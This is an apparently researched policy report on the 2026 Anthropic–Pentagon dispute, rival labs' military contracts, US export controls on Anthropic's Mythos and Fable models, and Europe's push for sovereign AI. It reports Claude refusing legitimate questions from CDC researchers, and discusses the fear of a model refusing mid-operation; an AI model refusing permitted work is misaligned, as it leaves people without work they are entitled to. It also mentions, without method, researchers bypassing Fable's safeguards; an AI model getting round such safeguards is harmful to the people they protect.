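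Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority also disagreed on points that the wording of the laws doesn't explain. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violates the First Amendment. The majority found that officials had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that they would have tolerated the criticism, as they had for years. Lin had also reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's posts as official actions. Those posts, with their talk of "arrogance and betrayal", are strong evidence that the two men wanted to punish Anthropic. But nothing in the record suggests that Hegseth would have made the threat if Anthropic had accepted his terms and gone on criticising him. Lin also thought Anthropic was entitled to a hearing before the designation, whereas the majority thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough.

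Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government call any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing lawful terms that officials disliked. Her reading of the list is better, since Congress would have had little need to mention malice if it meant to cover every deliberate change to a product. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other, and presumably intended the difference.

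On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

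For now, Lin's permanent order blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from work on its contracts. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, contractors may generally keep using Claude for unrelated business, such as payroll.

### Why the judges treated training as a risk

Once the Pentagon or its contractors have installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. Michael told the California court in March that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but a week later he warned only about future versions.

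The D.C. Circuit majority upheld the designation anyway, because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude, before delivery, to decline certain tasks. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will manipulate how a product works in a way that denies or disrupts its function. Katsas reasoned that this training is manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word, so manipulation was a "certainty". He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he thought the law was about what a supplier does to a product, whatever the reason.

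The majority then asked whether Hegseth could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse at a bad moment. It relied partly on an episode in 2025, when Claude refused to answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem with the government's help, so the episode is weak evidence about Claude Gov. The underlying worry is still reasonable, because nobody can test a model on every situation that a war might produce, and a model that mistakenly refuses a biologist might also refuse a medic or a gunner. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas asked about this unpredictability at the hearing in May, and that Rao called the model a "black box".

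This reasoning is too broad because it applies to every frontier lab. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The reasoning could even apply to ordinary software since, as National Law Review points out, a company that can cut off customers who don't pay could also "deny" the government a product. If the full court lets the ruling stand, the government could cite a lab's safety training as grounds for excluding it whenever the two disagreed about something else.

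A model trained to refuse to help with a coup might also qualify, since its maker would have deliberately altered its function. The Pentagon would presumably not object to that refusal in public, but a Secretary who did object would have a precedent.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI says it kept the same two limits as Anthropic and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. On 2 March the company announced a new clause against intentionally surveilling Americans, including with data bought from brokers. The Pentagon confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need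 a separate agreement.

The added clause closes a large part of the gap that Amodei had complained about, at least on paper. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for a search aimed at foreigners that also sweeps up Americans. The weapons clause is weaker, because it depends on policy that the Pentagon itself writes. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text dates the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but not the "Department policy" that sets out when a human must be in control.

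OpenAI relies more on engineering. It runs the models on cloud servers, keeps control of the filters that screen requests, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. Running the models in the cloud rules out some autonomous weapons, such as a drone that must keep operating after it loses its data link, but not weapons with a reliable connection. OpenAI also claims that its agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's had. That is right in one respect, because Claude Gov's two bans were only written rules, and Anthropic had no way to see whether anyone was breaking them.

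Outsiders can't check how well any of this works. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about mass surveillance "misleading at best". Both articles appeared in the first days of the deal. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports the suspicion that OpenAI's safeguards had to be weaker, because Hegseth had just refused to concede the same points to Anthropic. Hegseth may instead have agreed because OpenAI accepted the phrase he wanted and put its limits elsewhere in the contract, which let him say he had won.

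Google's terms, agreed in April, seem looser, but less is known about them. They allow "any lawful government purpose", a phrase that The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* traces to a single anonymous source for The Information. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites its own source for the main point. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Its spokesperson said the company still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on language with no legal force.

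| Company | Permitted uses | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Who controls the safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until March 2026 | Most national security work | Two outright bans in the contract | Nobody could block a request with them, and Anthropic couldn't see their results |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | In the contract, largely tied to existing law and policy | OpenAI |
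| Google | Any lawful government purpose, as reported | A stated commitment, reportedly with no veto | Google, which reportedly adjusts them on request |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported | Not reported |

The comparison makes the Pentagon's stated fear look odd. OpenAI can update its filters while the military is using its models, so it could block a request during an operation far more easily than Anthropic could. Yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI and excluded Anthropic. Officials seem to have cared more about whether a company would concede the principle than about whether it could interfere.

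A lab can refuse more quietly by withdrawing from a particular project. In February, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports, citing Bloomberg. A company can decline to build a particular weapon without permission, but it is much harder to keep a general model out of that weapon after delivering the model for any lawful use.

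### What is known about Claude in the Iran war

The Iran war began the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. His order gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations there. In April, Axios found that the Pentagon was still using them. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using these tools and said that people make the final decisions.

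Claude's role there is much less clear. Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the project Google left in 2018, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Officials quoted in the press blamed old intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

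Amodei told an interviewer in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. That is believable, because Anthropic can't see what the military asks its models. This lack of visibility also weakens a limit that exists only in a contract, because the company depends on its customer to report any violation.

There is no public evidence that anyone broke Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare. A system that suggests targets for an officer to approve would probably comply with the ban, but approval can become a formality. One officer approving 1,000 targets in a day without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each, and ten officers dividing the targets would have had about 14 minutes for each. Nobody outside the military knows how many people approved the strikes or how long they took to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy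 group, has asked Congress to guarantee at least a few seconds for each decision, which would rule out only the hastiest approvals.

By November the military had apparently stopped using Claude. Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using it for "war activities", though some Pentagon offices may still have been using it for other purposes. Other agencies never entirely stopped working with Anthropic. The National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos model by the spring, according to news reports in the California court's record.

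### Keeping limits after taking sides

Anthropic kept its two limits, and refusing did not ruin it. In March it warned the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. On 19 November it went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Most of its customers are businesses that don't work for the Pentagon, and the original contract was tiny compared with its revenue. A start-up that earned most of its money from the military could not have refused as safely. A lab that wants to be able to refuse should avoid relying on one government for its income.

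Whether a lab can refuse also depends on the kind of work it has agreed to do. Once Claude was running on classified networks, the Pentagon could describe any limit on its use as a danger to soldiers, and the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to interfere during a war. If Anthropic had sold only defensive cybersecurity tools, Hegseth would have found it harder to argue that a ban on autonomous weapons threatened military operations.

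Hegseth never carried out the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether a president can order a lab to retrain a model without its limits. A lab that defeats one measure in court may soon face another, and officials can also pressure a lab outside defence contracts. In June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its newest models, The Free Press reported.

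But the refusal may have done little to prevent the uses Anthropic objected to. OpenAI replaced it within hours and Google followed two months later on what appear to be looser terms. Both say they oppose the same two uses. If all three had insisted on outright bans from the start, the Pentagon would have had to accept the bans, rely on xAI or do without the best models. Instead, each deal made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI told the government it opposed the designation, but neither company made its contract depend on the outcome.

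A law would solve this problem, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. It would also address Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives, since Congress would set the limits. Campaigners hoped to put safeguards for military AI into the 2026 defence policy bill, although Axios judged in April that Congress was far from passing any. Until it does, the limits on American military AI will depend mostly on which suppliers the Pentagon chooses and how much each is willing to lose by refusing its demands.

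## Who decides on release and on access from abroad

Until the spring of 2026, American labs decided largely on their own when to release a model and which people and companies around the world could use it. Since then the US government has ordered one lab to cut off foreign users, asked another to delay a release, and set up a review process that it keeps secret.

### How a lab keeps customers out

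The simplest way to control access from abroad is a list of supported countries. A lab can check where a customer connects from and which country issued the phone number and bank card. Free Malaysia Today (2025) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its products in China. A country list stops most ordinary people and any company that wants a proper contract, but not a programmer in Wuhan who rents a server in Tokyo or buys access from a reseller.

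An ownership test catches companies in permitted countries that have owners in barred ones. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. The Shenzhen company's share of the Dublin firm is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, but it can win every vote in both companies. Anthropic's September 2025 rule is broad enough to cover this case because it bars any firm whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported country, and majority ownership is only one example.

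TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called the ban the first public one of its kind by a major American AI firm, and reported that it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. According to The Decoder, the companies affected might include ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. But the rule works only against a company that buys under its own name, and Anthropic later accused Alibaba of using fake accounts. The rule also excludes a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that only wants to schedule hospital appointments.

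Identity checks make fake accounts harder to create, because each one needs a real person's documents. But a passport doesn't show who its holder works for or who else uses the account. Many people also use a model through another company's product, and the lab may see only that company's account.

The strictest method is to release a model only to chosen partners. This excludes almost everyone, including millions of harmless users, and the model can still leak. Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model within weeks of its limited release, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic Plan to Expand Mythos Access Is Opposed by White House*.

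### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the plan to give defenders a head start instead. Eleven outside organisations, all American, joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

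The independent developer Simon Willison supported the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), accepting that the software industry needed time to prepare before such abilities spread. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June, and checking and fixing them had become the hard part.

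A foreign country can benefit from this work without having the model, because it receives the fixes to shared software such as Windows. But Microsoft won't examine the payment software that a French bank wrote for itself. The bank needs the model to check that software, or help from someone who has it.

European officials therefore had good reason to complain. The Next Web (2026) reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks use every day. No EU institution could see the findings. Britain was better placed because its AI Security Institute had tested the model. The institute found that Mythos completed expert-level hacking tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).

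Anthropic at first declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI meanwhile offered the European Commission its own cybersecurity model. In late May Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). ENISA then became the first EU institution that Anthropic invited to join Glasswing.

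On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* gives a list of countries from the Financial Times that includes France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, all friendly to the United States. Hospitals in Vietnam or Kenya would have to rely on repairs to the software they share with richer countries.

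The US government was already influencing these choices without any legal order. In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about new partners were continuing, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Five weeks later, after what it called close collaboration with the government, Anthropic added twice as many organisations, and neither side has explained what changed.

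### The June export directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, especially hacking, and gave only Glasswing partners access to Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the Trump administration. Officials feared that attackers could use the method to get help with hacking. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem.

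On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided evidence only verbally. According to National Law Review (2026), this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

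Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign connections would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston would have kept access that the order forbade. It would also have cut off an American tourist in Paris, which the order didn't require. Reddie adds that shutting down access may have served a political purpose.

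The government withdrew its controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners", listed in an annex, could use Mythos 5 without a licence. The permission extended to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's. The list covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it had disappeared.

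In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models", in the words of a Lutnick letter quoted by The Indian Express (2026). Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

- Designated US agencies will get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them.
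- Anthropic will quickly report significant ways around its safeguards, and will share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other labs on a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but the filter rejects more of the harmless programming requests that ordinary customers make.

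The settlement brought Anthropic closer to the American government. Anthropic had already let American officials test models before release for nearly two years, and it now promised them more access while its foreign partners were still waiting. The Commerce Department can also withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An American lab that promised equal access to every country could keep that promise only as long as Washington allowed it.

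ENISA had been invited but still had no access on 1 July, the Commission said in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, without the newer version 5.1. Anthropic had expected rival companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, so the three-month delay used up a quarter to a half of ENISA's head start.

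### Whether answering a question is an export

Export law developed to govern things that cross borders, such as a machine or a file of blueprints. When an engineer in Lyon asks Fable a question, she gets an answer while the model's weights can stay on a server in the United States. Reddie observes that access to a capability crosses the border, while possession of the technology stays at home.

A model's answer could be an export if it contained controlled technical information, but most answers are about things like spreadsheets and holiday plans. A rule based on the content of answers would restrict only a few of them. The directive instead restricted all use of the models.

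The deemed-export rule is the nearest precedent for restricting foreigners inside the country, but it concerns foreigners who see the controlled technology itself. Somebody who chats with Fable never sees its weights and learns almost nothing about building a frontier model.

The Commerce Department's past guidance is another reason to doubt the directive's legal basis. In 2009 the department advised that a company selling computing power over the internet was not exporting anything merely because foreigners used the service. The House also thought a new law was needed to control remote use of chips, so it is hard to see why existing law would already cover remote use of a model.

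The government's best answer is that Congress gave it broad powers over software and technology in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and that foreign users can get most of a model's value without holding the weights. The second point is true and is a good reason to write a law about access. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, so no court decided whether the existing law was enough.

Even companies that wanted to comply with the order would have found it hard. Suppose an insurer in Ohio has built Fable into its claims software, and one of its claims handlers is Canadian. The insurer would have had to stop her from using the feature and check whether any automated system sent her work to the model. National Law Review advised companies to trace every such connection, including those inside products bought from suppliers.

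Export law also places the fewest restrictions on the models that are hardest to control. Reddie notes that these restrictions have so far not applied to open-weight models, because nobody can contain a file once it is public.

### GPT-5.6 and approval customer by customer

OpenAI faced a similar demand before its next release. Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices, which handle cybersecurity and science policy, asked it to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 so that the government could test the model first. According to The Decoder, Altman told employees on 24 June that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. Two days later OpenAI released the model to about 20 organisations, which it did not name.

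WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* described how the approvals worked. OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it. OpenAI's executives said they couldn't share details of how officials chose. The company planned to add more customers the following week, including some abroad.

OpenAI had judged the model to be below the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety policy. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some parts of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* still defended a cautious release, because such tests can't cover every way people might combine a model with other tools.

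The announcement said this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from companies, security teams and partners abroad. The Indian Express reported that Altman accepted the need for extensive safety testing but said he disliked the idea of the government picking customers. That distinction is sensible, because officials can test whether a model is dangerous without deciding which customers may use it.

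OpenAI's delay was legally voluntary, as the company said. But the government asked for it less than two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off its best models, and OpenAI could easily imagine what might follow a refusal. OpenAI still got better treatment, since its customers had to wait for something new, while Anthropic's lost a product they had already built into their work. The reason may just be timing, because officials reached OpenAI before its launch but learned of the problem with Fable after its release.

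### The review that Washington keeps private

Formal government testing had begun more openly. On 5 May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. The companies may supply versions with some safeguards removed so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were renegotiated at about the same time.

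President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), went further. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and then "collaborate" with it to select those partners, so the lab and the state choose customers together.

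The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, but this limits only that section. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to achieve much the same result as mandatory licensing for Fable.

Officials finished the detailed framework by early August and decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people briefed at White House meetings. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open-weight models and leaves unclear whether an allied government can be a trusted partner.

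During the 30 days, the lab would keep the model in a highly secure system, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. The delay could slow the lab's research as well as its sales, because staff couldn't freely use the new model to help build the next one. It would still take up only about one month of a seven-month lead over China.

The government has a good reason to keep the hacking test secret. A lab that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and a foreign state would learn which abilities the government worries about most. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model, the time limits or the rules for choosing partners. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Smaller labs have the most to lose from secrecy, since a start-up that wasn't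 invited can't plan around rules it has never seen. Nolan (2026) reported that critics warned the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The think tank leans towards the Democrats, but events in June support its view. The main exception is open-weight models, which the framework excludes. This is odd because a lab can never withdraw an open-weight model, yet may publish it at once, while an equally dangerous model that could be withdrawn waits for review.

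The White House Accord of September did not fill these gaps. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method, and none of its four layers of control governs which foreign customers may have a model.

### The case for state control

If a model helps criminals shut down a hospital, the patients suffer while the lab still keeps its subscription fees. A company that earns money from a release shouldn't be the only judge of whether the release is safe. Anthropic accepts this, and says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The government may also know things that a lab doesn't, such as which foreign hackers are trying to get the model.

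A state can also bind every lab under its jurisdiction. If Anthropic holds back a dangerous model and OpenAI sells an equally dangerous one, Anthropic's caution protects hardly anyone. A rule for both companies would work better, at least until foreign labs caught up.

Private control has its own problem of legitimacy. For several weeks in the spring of 2026, Anthropic and its advisers decided whose banks and power stations got help first. Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, warned in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that selective distribution creates a bottleneck for access to the model's cyber capabilities. Europeans can't vote out Anthropic's managers or the US president, so giving the decision to the US government solves this problem only for Americans.

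### The case against it

The June directive shows how badly a state can use this power. Officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but they restricted access by nationality. The order cut off a Canadian nurse with no interest in hacking and did not bar an American criminal, for whom the workaround would have worked equally well.

The order may also have prevented very little. Anthropic says that several older models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws in the software that the Amazon researchers had used, though Anthropic ran those tests itself and wanted the order lifted. It also reports that CAISI's researchers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong, and the government lifted the order after eighteen days. Officials could not have known all this on the first evening, so a short suspension was defensible, but controls that lasted this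 long and began without a written explanation were much harder to defend.

The security teams approved for Mythos 5 couldn't use it for two weeks. The harm to defenders was probably moderate, since Anthropic kept its other models available. A longer suspension, or one that covered every strong model, would give attackers using Chinese models a real advantage over defenders who had no models to use.

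Secret rules also invite favouritism. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime", and that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, complained that it had no consistent rules. A company that lost out would have no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal.

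Anthropic had particular reason to suspect retaliation in June, because it was suing the same administration over the Pentagon's supply-chain label. Lutnick gave it more reason when he described the two weeks of talks as making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Still, the evidence for retaliation is weak, because Amazon's finding was real, the government restored access fairly quickly, and it also restricted OpenAI, with which it was on good terms. But without published criteria, officials can't prove that their decisions are fair.

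### What a fair procedure would need

Anthropic asks for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The requirements are easier to see if we consider how the events of June would have gone under such a law.

On 12 June the Commerce Department could have ordered an immediate hold of, say, five days. The order would have covered only the abilities that worried officials, or the whole model if Anthropic couldn't block those abilities separately. Officials would have given written reasons the same day and shown Anthropic the evidence in confidence. Approved security teams would have kept their access unless the evidence was about them.

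CAISI would then have tested whether the method gave attackers anything they couldn't already get from older or foreign models. If it didn't, the hold would have ended automatically. Otherwise, the government could have extended it, and Anthropic could have appealed to a judge cleared to see the secret evidence. Such an appeal would need new legislation, because the 2018 export law exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court.

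The law would also need a standard for how serious a flaw is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to discover. These criteria are sensible, but a public body, rather than the companies selling the models, should set the scores that trigger a suspension. It should apply the same scores to every developer, including those that plan to publish their weights.

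Foreign access needs published rules of its own. The US government could state which countries' organisations qualify, what security they must have and how soon officials must answer a request. Under such rules, ENISA would have known in June what it had to do to get Mythos and when to expect a decision. Washington could still refuse a hostile army's request, and it could answer an ally's hospitals before the head start ran out.

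## How other countries respond

A hospital in Lyon that drafts its discharge letters with an American model runs three risks. Washington could cut off its access, as it did to foreign users of Anthropic's two strongest models in June 2026. An American court or intelligence agency could obtain patients' records. The model's output could also be biased towards an American view of the world, though this hardly matters for discharge letters and might matter much more for history lessons. Chinese models carry the same risks to different degrees.

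Taking sides causes only part of this. The first two risks come mostly from a lab's nationality, so promising neutrality does little to reduce them. A lab has much more control over the third risk, because it trains the model.

### Being cut off

After the June order, the European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, complained to the Commission that a market of 450 million people had lost access to the latest technology overnight. He evidently blamed Washington and still trusted the lab, since he wanted the EU to persuade Anthropic to move its headquarters to Europe. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to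 Europe* describes the idea as unrealistic.

Nine days before the order, the EU proposed its main plan for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run without permission from a foreign company or government. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) sets out two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI. The order can't have caused the plan, but it made the plan look more urgent.

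Very little of the money is certain. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that the headline sums, such as €200 billion for data centres by 2036, are mostly targets for investment that the Commission hopes to attract. The figures announced since then need the same caution:

| Plan | Headline figure | Public money behind it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | €30 billion | About €1 billion secured from the EU, with a similar sum expected from member states |
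| EU Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | No budget yet |
| EU "tech sovereignty" as a whole | At least €500 billion | None: this is an estimate of the investment needed |
| UK Sovereign AI and related schemes | £140 million | £140 million in the autumn 2026 Budget |

The gigafactories are very large data centres for training and running AI. On 30 July, the EU called for bids to build up to seven. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, for a total of at least 600,000. According to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*, the French lab Mistral borrowed $830 million in February against a data centre with 13,800 Nvidia chips, or about $60,000 a chip. At the same rate, 600,000 chips would cost $36 billion, which the €30 billion headline figure would roughly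 cover but the €1 billion would not.

Governments would spend their share on computing time, which guarantees each site a first customer. The official plan allows for up to €10 billion of public money, but most of it depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the winners are due to be chosen in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of that choice. The EU has since extended the November deadline for bids, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists dates up to 4 February. European labs will therefore probably wait until late 2028 for these chips.

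The chips will probably be American too. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to european.cloud (2026). Europe would still be better off than if it rented access to a model, because an export ban would stop new deliveries but a data centre in Spain full of Nvidia chips would keep working for years.

Europe also needs a model to run on them. In June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. The prize was up to 2.5% of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for a year. That is modest help for a project meant to match the frontier, and Europe is far behind. American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025,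 Chinese developers 35, and all of Europe, including Britain, two, according to a report to the Commission cited in TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*.

Britain is spending less but has budgeted the money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying the country "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary from the industry's trade association, techUK, divides the £140 million for sovereign AI into £60 million for a state investment fund and £80 million for buying research and development from British companies, with a little more for a chip-design academy. The Budget package also includes up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic for work on biological threats. The two American labs are therefore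 contributing more to the package, at least on paper, than the government is spending on sovereign AI.

European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try to build its own models. The Decoder quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and run its own because American ones can disappear "at any time". Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. The threats are essential because a contract alone can't protect a European customer from an American export order.

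### Who can reach the data

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a US company to hand over data it controls wherever the servers are, even if a European buyer has asked the company to keep its data in Frankfurt. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, an executive at Microsoft France, told French senators under oath that he couldn't guarantee French citizens' data would never be handed over this way.

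This fear is mostly about cloud companies, whose servers run many of the labs' models. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) cites a finding that Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company control 85% of Canada's cloud resources.

The Commission has responded by proposing the Cloud and AI Development Act. According to Harvard's Belfer Center (2026), its aims include reducing the public sector's reliance on the United States and at least tripling European data-centre capacity by 2035. *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that the plan would favour European firms in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so the proposal has not yet shifted any contracts to European firms.

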